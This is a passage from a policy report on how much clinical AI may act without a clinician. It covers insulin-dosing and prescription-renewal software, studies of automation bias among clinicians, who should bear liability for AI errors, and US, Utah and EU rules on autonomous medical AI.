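Suppose the plan has the software average three morning readings, add two units of insulin if the average is above 130, and never go above 40 units. (These numbers are illustrative.) A patient on 12 units reports readings of 135, 128 and 115. The average is 126, so the dose stays the same. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average becomes 138 and the dose rises to 14 units.

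The calculation limits the dose error from a misheard number to two units, though it doesn't correct the number itself. A language model that chose the dose freely could turn 12 units into 120. Repeated mistakes could still push the dose up step by step, so the plan needs a maximum dose and a response to low blood sugar. A connected meter would avoid the mishearing.

The clinician approves the plan but not each new dose, so the adjustments are AI-initiated. The patient is the last check before the injection and can catch an absurd dose, but few patients would question two extra units.

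The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was similar enough to d-Nav, an existing insulin product. The company tested whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely, but the FDA's summary includes no clinical study of it. The agency also agreed in advance to certain updates, such as new default blood sugar targets and a higher limit on the maximum dose that clinicians can set. These updates must keep the dose calculation deterministic.

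UpDoc and Doctronic limit their software in different ways. Doctronic's software makes an open-ended judgement about whether a drug still suits the patient, but it can only repeat the old dose or call a doctor. UpDoc's software can change the dose, but it follows a formula based on a judgement the clinician has already made. Anyone can check that formula in advance, while assessing Doctronic's judgement requires examining many cases.

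### Three kinds of authority

| | Repeating an order | Adjusting within a plan | Starting a new drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Doctronic | UpDoc | Nolla Health |
| What a clinician has decided for this patient | The drug and dose, perhaps long ago | The drug, the limits and the rule for changes | Nothing, unless a clinician reviews the case |
| What the software decides | Whether to continue | The next dose | The diagnosis and the treatment |
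| Typical mistake | Continuing a drug that no longer suits the patient | Using a wrong blood sugar reading | Treating the wrong illness |
| Does the patient's past use help? | Yes, they have taken this dose | Partly, they know the drug but not the new dose | No |

Starting a drug usually takes the most judgement, and it is the decision doctors are most reluctant to leave to AI. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, at most 5% of American prescribers supported letting AI write any given kind of new prescription without sign-off. But the risk depends on the drug as well as on whether AI is starting or continuing it. A new acne cream will rarely do serious harm, while continuing a blood thinner in someone who has started to bleed could be fatal. Utah's decision to try AI-written new prescriptions for mild acne is therefore less reckless than it may sound.

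The original prescriber shouldn't answer for a renewal, because that doctor chose the drug but may not know that the software has renewed it. Doctronic, which develops and deploys the software, should answer for the decision to continue the drug. During the phase when its doctors approve each renewal in advance, they should answer for careless reviews, but not for facts that the company gave them no way to discover. The state should answer for the drugs it allowed on the list and for any decision to move to the next phase, even though the agreement requires Doctronic to cover claims against the AI office.

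When software adjusts a dose under a clinician's plan, the clinician should answer for an unsafe target or maximum dose in that plan. UpDoc should answer if the app records a spoken reading incorrectly or the software misapplies the rule. The clinic also has to monitor the incoming data. If a patient's blood sugar stays high for weeks at the maximum dose, the software can't raise the dose further, and somebody at the clinic has to change the plan.

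If software diagnoses acne and starts a patient on a drug, but the patient has something else, no earlier doctor shares responsibility for the decision. A clinician who reviews the case before treatment should answer for that review. Once the company stops using a clinician for this review, it should answer for both the diagnosis and the prescription, as a doctor would, and should have enough insurance to pay for any harm.

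## Does a human reviewer make the decision safe, and is it fair to blame the reviewer?

A human reviewer makes a decision safer only by catching mistakes, and experiments suggest that clinicians miss many of them. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% wrong. A reviewer who checks them all and catches 30% of the 100 errors approves the other 70. At two minutes per decision, the checks take about 333 hours, or about 11 hours for each error caught. The review doesn't help the 70 patients whose errors were missed, but a clinician is now on record as having approved those decisions. Whether that clinician deserves the blame depends mostly on whether the hospital made it possible to catch the errors.

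### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice and counting how many follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

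In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program that looks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). In ten of the scans, the program had marked an aneurysm where there was none. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists received written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimate was wrong half of the time.

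| What the researchers measured | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly, with right advice → with wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 81.3% → 24.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: falsely marked spots that readers rated as certainly normal, without AI → with AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
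| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct choice of next step, with right estimate → with wrong estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | No such group | 90.7% → 89.3% |

More experienced readers were less affected by wrong advice in all three studies, but even the most experienced mammogram readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. The groups were small, with only three readers at each experience level in the aneurysm study.

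The least experienced readers in that study also gained the most from the program. With its help they found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. Readers can't tell in advance which marks are false, so it's hard to make them less trusting without losing some of this benefit.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The others, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the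 model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably lowered the scores of those who read them by more than the difference between the two groups.

The format of the advice seems to matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases along with GPT-4's diagnoses, some of which were wrong. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation repeated it 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses repeated the wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list apparently made the top entry more convincing. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made between four and seven mistakes depending on the format.

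Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI for reasons other than automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses. The paper lists the assistant's maker among its author affiliations. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but doctors who couldn't see it also gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The difference could be due to chance.

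So a large part of the agreement may come from cases that doctors and software both tend to get wrong. That would weaken review as a safeguard, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake without the software can't catch it by being more alert.

None of these figures shows how often reviewers catch errors in a real clinic. In the experiments with planted errors, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong, which should have made an attentive reader suspicious. In the opening example, the reviewer sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. A nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* said, "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works." As models improve, reviewers will have even less practice at finding errors.

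But clinicians may take more care with a real patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical analysis could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

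People defer to colleagues as well as to machines. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms.

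### When the check does more harm than good

Reviewers also wrongly change some correct decisions, which the break-even test took into account. If the reviewer in the opening example did this to 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that would add 99 errors to the 70 missed ones, making 169 errors with review compared with 100 without it. As software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that they could wrongly change.

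*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published in JAMA in August 2026, predicts that AI working alone will provide better care than physicians using AI in some, maybe many, areas of medicine by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the evidence. The essay relies heavily on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. When people alone did better than AI, combining the two improved results, but when AI alone did better, the combination did worse than AI alone. The essay attributes the worse results partly to experts overriding good advice because they distrust algorithms, and partly to loss of skill.

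The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Both sides have an interest in the answer. Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, runs Curai Health, and his co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The association represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

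The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Its argument also depends on the AI being better at the task, which a hospital can't assume. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on patients with osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones fragile. Five or more radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. One tired reviewer won't do as well as five radiologists who agree, but before a hospital removes its reviewers, it should check a sample of their disagreements with the AI to see who was right.

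An average can also hide the benefit of review. A reviewer who makes many small mistakes but stops an occasional fatal one may increase the number of errors and still save lives.

### Does using AI make reviewers worse?

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without the software, and daily use of AI may erode that ability. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Before their centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After AI had become routine, that figure fell to 22.4% for the colonoscopies they did without it. The fall matters because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more bowel cancers.

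The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. It also can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention. Doctors who are used to a program that marks suspicious spots might look less carefully on days without it, then recover the habit within a week. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which used Norway's national registry to study the question, notes that little evidence exists so far on whether such software improves or erodes skill over time.

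A hospital can check for itself whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them do some cases without AI and tracking their results. If their skill is fading, they will catch a smaller share of errors over the years even if the software stays the same, so a trial from the first year will overstate how safe the arrangement still is.

### How to make review work better

Health care providers often buy the software to save time, which makes it tempting to cut review time too. Kim and colleagues found that readers spent an average of 136 seconds on a scan with AI and 179 without it. If a manager sets the workload by the faster figure, readers have no spare time for a doubtful scan. AI doesn't always save time. The Spanish family doctors' consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

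People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The reviewer should therefore see the evidence on the same screen as the decision, such as the latest kidney test beside a request to renew metformin. Doctronic's doctors in Utah couldn't check such results because the company didn't have patients' medical records.

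An explanation written by the software is a poor substitute for the data. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step; they were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model removed much of the benefit to physicians, and that showing them the model's reasoning didn't restore it. Physicians may find a wrong diagnosis more persuasive when it comes with a fluent argument.

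**Reviewers can record their own opinion before the software reveals its answer.** They can still change a right answer to a wrong one afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. Recording a first opinion exposes every disagreement with the software, so the hospital can send those cases to a second reader. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task each time, so the hospital saves little labour.

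**Planted test cases.** A hospital usually can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss, because most of those errors are never discovered. It can estimate the number by adding known errors to the queue, as airport security systems do when they insert images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. If a hospital plants 20 incorrect prescription renewals for invented patients and a doctor catches six, the doctor's catch rate is about 30%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, and the system must stop any that the doctor approves from reaching a pharmacy. Staff will accept the tests more readily if the hospital uses poor results to fix the workload or the screen design before using them to judge anyone.

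**Giving the reviewer fewer cases** allows them to look at each one properly. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. In the same 333 hours, the reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each case. If that raises the catch rate to 70%, the reviewer catches 42 errors instead of 30, but the 40 errors among the other 9,000 decisions go unchecked. If the software selected cases no better than chance, the 1,000 cases would contain only ten errors, and the reviewer would catch seven.

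The method therefore depends on a good signal of doubt. The software's own confidence may not be good enough, since chatbots have missed psychiatric emergencies with high confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians that used other models to produce the signal. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice.

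The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, and the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. The result is still promising because a traffic light costs almost nothing to add. A clinic that focuses its review on the red and amber cases should also check a random sample of the green ones, or it won't learn which errors the signal misses.

### The case for blaming the reviewer less

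Clinicians often have little say over how the review works, yet they are the easiest people to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

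One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot switched off over the Atlantic, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had minutes to work out what was wrong. A doctor who approves 99 correct decisions and then receives a wrong one is in a similar position, but usually has no alarm to warn them.

Lawton and colleagues argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that when software recommends and a clinician decides, the clinician may be reduced to a "sanity check" on the software but remains legally answerable for the result. The clinician then acts as a "liability sink", drawing liability away from the developer and the hospital as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. They would prefer to divide the work in ways that leave clinicians more room to consider what the patient wants.

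Elish is mainly concerned with who gets blamed after an accident. Lawton and colleagues also object to having clinicians spend the day checking a machine's recommendations. If they are right, fairer courts would solve only part of the problem, because clinicians would still be doing that job.

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* describes how the blame ends up with clinicians. Developers call their product a mere tool, and hospitals point to the vendor's promises. Clinicians can be held liable both for following harmful advice and for ignoring helpful advice, which the paper calls a double bind. (A later section covers how courts treat them.)

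Fear of blame can also distort the review. Two of the radiologists Kim and colleagues studied said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the software marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of the possible legal consequences. The patient then gets an unnecessary scan, and the hospital loses the radiologist's independent opinion.

### The case for holding the reviewer to account

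These arguments don't excuse every missed error. A professional who accepts a tool and is paid to check its work owes the patient a real check. Pharmacists don't control the doctors who write prescriptions, but we would still blame a pharmacist who handed over ten times the normal dose without reading the label, because the pharmacist controls that check. The patient may also have agreed to let AI take part only because a doctor would look at the result.

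This reply is strongest when the clinician chose to use the tool. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could have ignored ChatGPT, and some did. It is weaker when a hospital buys the software and tells a nurse to clear 200 alerts per shift. The nurse can't refuse without risking their job, and the hospital shouldn't expect the scrutiny of a five-minute review if it allows only 30 seconds per alert.

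A missed error is also weak evidence of carelessness. If careful reviewers catch only 30% of a certain kind of error, they will usually miss one. Judging a reviewer fairly would mean comparing them with colleagues who had the same cases, time and information. Planted test cases can provide that comparison.

### What staff expect to answer for

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* reports interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, held between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants expected to hand tasks over to AI but remain responsible for the outcome. "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible," one physician said. Nurses expected that a patient harmed by the software would come to them, and that they would have to deal with it even if they hadn't made the decision.

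Participants also expected checking to become a new kind of work, which might use up the time that automation saved. One nurse worried about never being finished, because the software would keep running after the shift ended and might need someone to step in. Participants wanted to know what the software had done and why, be able to disagree with it, and have clear limits on what it could do alone.

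After a briefing on agentic AI from the researchers, the volunteers mostly discussed systems they had never used, so the study records expectations more than experience. It also can't show who ought to be responsible, because people can accept blame they don't deserve. But their expectations will affect how they work. Staff who think they will be blamed for everything may check all of the AI's work, and the hospital will then save no time.

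### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

A reviewer can fairly be held to account for a missed error if all of these conditions hold:

- **Information:** The reviewer could see the facts that would have revealed the error.
- **Time:** The workload left enough time to read each case and investigate the doubtful ones.
- **Authority:** The reviewer could stop or change the decision before it did harm, without being punished for slowing things down.
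- **Competence:** The reviewer could do the task unaided and knew about the software's main weaknesses.
- **A realistic chance:** Tests had shown that careful reviewers usually catch this kind of error under these conditions.

A doctor who approves a renewal without opening a record that clearly shows kidney failure should answer for it if all five conditions hold. If the doctor was never shown the record, whoever designed the review should answer for it. If the doctor had only 20 seconds per case, the manager who set that pace should answer for it.

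A reviewer who knows the check is impossible still has a duty to report it. Doctors who keep signing decisions they have no time to read, and keep taking the fee, share responsibility with the hospital if they could have objected safely. A hospital that can't meet the conditions should stop presenting the signature as a safeguard. It should either keep the decision with a clinician from the start or let the software act without the signature, and then answer for the errors itself.

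## What do regulators and legislators let AI do without a clinician?

American law lets AI book appointments and report the result of a diabetic eye test without a clinician. It mostly doesn't let AI prescribe, and some states bar it from providing therapy. These limits come from federal device law, which governs the product and the uses a company may sell it for, and state medical practice law, which governs who may diagnose and prescribe. California and some other states also bar insurers from letting AI alone refuse care, though AI may approve it. The European Union regulates the product more heavily and will require human oversight, though not a human decision in every case.

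A system that treats patients usually has to satisfy both federal device law and state law on practising medicine, and satisfying one doesn't help with the other. UpDoc's insulin software has federal clearance, but in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because of the state rules. Doctronic has a state waiver for renewing prescriptions, but the waiver doesn't limit the FDA's powers. Eye-screening software has operated under both laws since 2018, probably because, as with a blood test, a clinician orders the test and a doctor treats whatever it finds.

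### When advice is not a device

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. Software has to meet all of them:

- It does not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern.
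- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations, without directing or replacing their judgement. Advice to patients doesn't qualify.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

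The guidance applies these conditions to dozens of examples:

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminds a doctor to order an HbA1c test | Can be exempt | The doctor can check the record and the guideline |
| Suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate | The doctor still makes the choice |
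| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | It gives a specific, urgent output |
| Indicates whether to move a stroke patient to a major stroke centre | Device | It directs an urgent decision |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Device | It advises the patient, and the decision is urgent |

The clinic in the opening example could display the same reminder. If its software places the order overnight instead, it fails the last two conditions, because no professional receives a recommendation to weigh and the order has gone out before the doctor reads the morning notice. Software outside the exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease, but ordering a test for a patient with diabetes seems to count as one. The FDA could still choose not to enforce its rules against such low-risk software.

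Software that only gives advice can also fall under device law when the situation is urgent. The agency doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

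Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the January guidance loosened the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the agency's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. Covington's reading seems right for software that acts by itself, because the new leniency covers single recommendations that a professional still reviews.

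A weakness of the exemption is that it depends on what the developer intends and discloses, not on what doctors do. Software can stay exempt even if doctors approve every recommendation without reading it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep requiring a clinician's click, whether or not it catches any errors. For example, the one-click HbA1c order can probably avoid FDA review, while the overnight order may need it, even though the doctor may check neither.

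Being regulated as a medical device doesn't bar a product from acting without a clinician. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But Agler warns developers that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval, the most demanding kind of review, once they add an autonomous function. The risk grid proposed in the FDA's paper might make it easier to predict which review a device needs, but Hall Render notes that the agency hasn't addressed whether its existing legal powers would cover the paper's ideas.

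### Why most scheduling software is outside device law

The 2016 law also excludes software "for administrative support of a health care facility" and names appointment schedules as an example. An agent that moves a skin check from Tuesday to Thursday therefore needs no FDA review, even if no staff member approves the change.

The exclusion depends on what a function does, so calling a product a scheduler doesn't exempt all of it. An agent that asks callers about chest pain and decides who needs a visit today is assessing patients as well as booking appointments. When one product combines both kinds of function, the FDA assesses the device function and can choose not to review the booking function.

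Software on the administrative side of this line can still cause serious harm. Overbooking software can make Black patients wait longer, and a rebooking queue can lose track of a suicidal patient's missed visit. Neither system needs FDA clearance, and no regulator tests either one before a clinic starts using it.

### What state law adds

States license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and punish people who practise without a licence. FDA clearance does not give a product one of these licences. In Utah, only a doctor may ordinarily issue a prescription, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox*. Federal drug law also relies on state licences, since it requires a licensed practitioner's prescription for most medicines. That may be one reason Utah puts a doctor's name on every prescription renewal in its pilots.

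The U.S. House of Representatives' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, is a bill that would change federal law to let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from Rep. David Schweikert's office, acknowledges that the bill doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. States and the FDA would have to settle those questions, so passing the bill would not be enough for AI to start prescribing.

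The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, updated in April 2026, lists no cosponsors and no further action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Utah's power to suspend its own rules

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) sets the terms on which the state's AI office can waive a rule, as it did for Doctronic. Each waiver agreement must state the limits on use, the safeguards, and what the company must report and tell consumers. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

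An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for 12 months each time. Doctronic's waiver began in October 2025, so it cannot run past October 2028. After that, the company must comply with the rule unless Utah has changed it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. It has so far kept controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients out of the pilots. A clinic would apply much the same criteria with the break-even test, although the office has not published a figure for how much harm is too much.

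The office's duties also conflict, because it has to foster innovation by the same companies it must protect the public from. Outside evaluators will join the clinicians who already vet new proposals. But the statute says the state is not responsible for any damages a participant causes, so if Utah widens a pilot too early, the consequences fall on the patient and the company. The main checks on the office are therefore its published agreements and its annual report to the legislature.

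In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) mentions an earlier project on certain dental diagnoses. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created their own regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal one, with waivers lasting up to ten years. Depending on its final terms, a federal waiver could also suspend federal device rules, which no state can do.

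### Four ways to make permission permanent

Because the waivers expire, Utah needs a longer-term system. The State of Utah has asked its Medical Licensing Board to help assess four models, which it calls "hypotheses":

| Model | How it would work | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative practice | AI works under a physician's collaboration and oversight | The physician may be too busy to oversee it properly |
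| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces standards afterwards | An update can change the licensed system overnight |
| Clinical trial framework | Structured, monitored trials supply the evidence | A trial doesn't decide who may use the system once it ends |
| Lifecycle management | Someone monitors harm, bias and declining performance for as long as the AI is in use | Monitoring doesn't decide who may start using it |

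Collaborative practice would be the easiest to adopt, since many nurse practitioners and pharmacists already work under agreements with physicians. But it would keep the problems of human review.

Licensing AI, starting with a supervised residency, is the more radical idea. A residency suits software that accepts open-ended requests, because supervisors can watch it handle many kinds of patient before they trust it with more. The FDA is considering a similar idea, a competency test inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. The state could also suspend a licence, which would cost the company revenue and stop every copy of the software at once.

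The analogy fails when the software changes. A doctor who passed an examination last year is still roughly the same doctor, but a company may have replaced its language model since then. In November 2025, participants at a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, discussed having a regulator approve a company's method for a task, such as adjusting blood pressure drugs safely. The company could then update the model without a full new application, but somebody would still have to test whether the new model followed the approved method.

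Utah could combine models by requiring evidence from trials before it grants a licence and monitoring afterwards to justify keeping it. This combination seems better than collaborative practice for software that acts alone, because it doesn't depend on a supervisor.

### State limits on AI therapy

States have been more restrictive about mental health. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself or conducting therapy with clients, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative and some supporting work. In the same year, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental or behavioural health care. Utah's H.B. 452 allows mental health chatbots but restricts their use of personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, attributes such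 differences to the federal government's slow progress on its own rules.

The bans protect people who might mistake a chatbot for a therapist. But PHTI reports that most people who turn to AI for mental health support use general-purpose chatbots, which aren't designed for therapy. A ban aimed at products sold as therapy may not cover those, so it could stop a company that has tested its chatbot in a clinical trial while leaving people free to confide in an untested one. A better rule would, at a minimum, require any chatbot that often handles conversations about mental health to direct people in crisis to human help.

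### Why insurers' AI may say yes but not no

An insurer's refusal can keep a patient from getting care, just as a doctor's can. Device law usually doesn't cover the software used in these refusals, because the administrative exclusion also applies to decisions about eligibility for health benefits. Other rules cover some of what device law leaves out.

**California's SB 1120**, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision. The law still lets insurers approve requests automatically.

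**WISeR**, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026, works similarly. Companies use AI to check requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, and a licensed clinician must review any request before the company refuses it. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests. Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll back the pilot, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

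In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI to replace physician review in coverage decisions. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a refusal, and to have their tools audited every year and after any major change to the model.

The asymmetry makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health. It also lets most patients get a faster decision. But it gives patients little protection if the human reviewer simply accepts the software's advice. Suppose software recommends refusing 150 of 1,000 requests, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong. If a hurried physician catches 30% of the errors, 35 patients are still wrongly refused, and the insurer can truthfully say that a physician decided every refusal.

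Families of Medicare patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing care and pressed staff to follow them. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care planning and that people make the coverage decisions, so a ban on AI deciding alone wouldn't resolve the dispute. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed.

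The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, the refusals that nobody appealed were probably wrong less than 90% of the time, because the patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases. Nobody knows how much less. An insurer or regulator could find out by having independent physicians examine a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not.

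H.R. 10210, a House bill, addresses the problem more directly than a simple ban does. It would require a licensed professional to evaluate the patient independently and would bar insurers from presuming that the AI's output is valid, according to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*. It was one of several AI proposals in 2026, and members introduced more in September, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance* (2026). Such a rule would still need to limit how many cases a reviewer handles per hour.

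The asymmetry also doesn't address two other kinds of harm. Patients whose requests the software doesn't approve have to wait for a person, and an insurer can lengthen that wait by hiring too few reviewers. Nobody checks the automatic approvals, although an unnecessary operation can injure a patient as well as waste money.

### The European Union

European law also allows software to act alone, as the certificates for ChestLink and Vara's mammogram software show. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a professional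 can check, so a developer can't avoid assessment by having a doctor sign off.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI in these devices counts as high-risk, and developers must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. This duty doesn't require anyone to approve each decision in advance, so an AI-initiated system could comply if a trained person could monitor and interrupt it. When that person has only seconds to override a decision, being able to stop the system offers little protection to the patient already affected.

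This duty doesn't yet bind device makers. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies it to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. Other parts of the Act are already in force, including bans on certain harmful uses of AI (since February 2025) and duties on companies that make general-purpose models (since August 2025).

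European data protection law comes closer to requiring a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that affect them significantly. When the decision relies on health data, the main exceptions are the patient's explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. A hospital that lets software triage patients by itself would need one of these exceptions.

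### The United Kingdom

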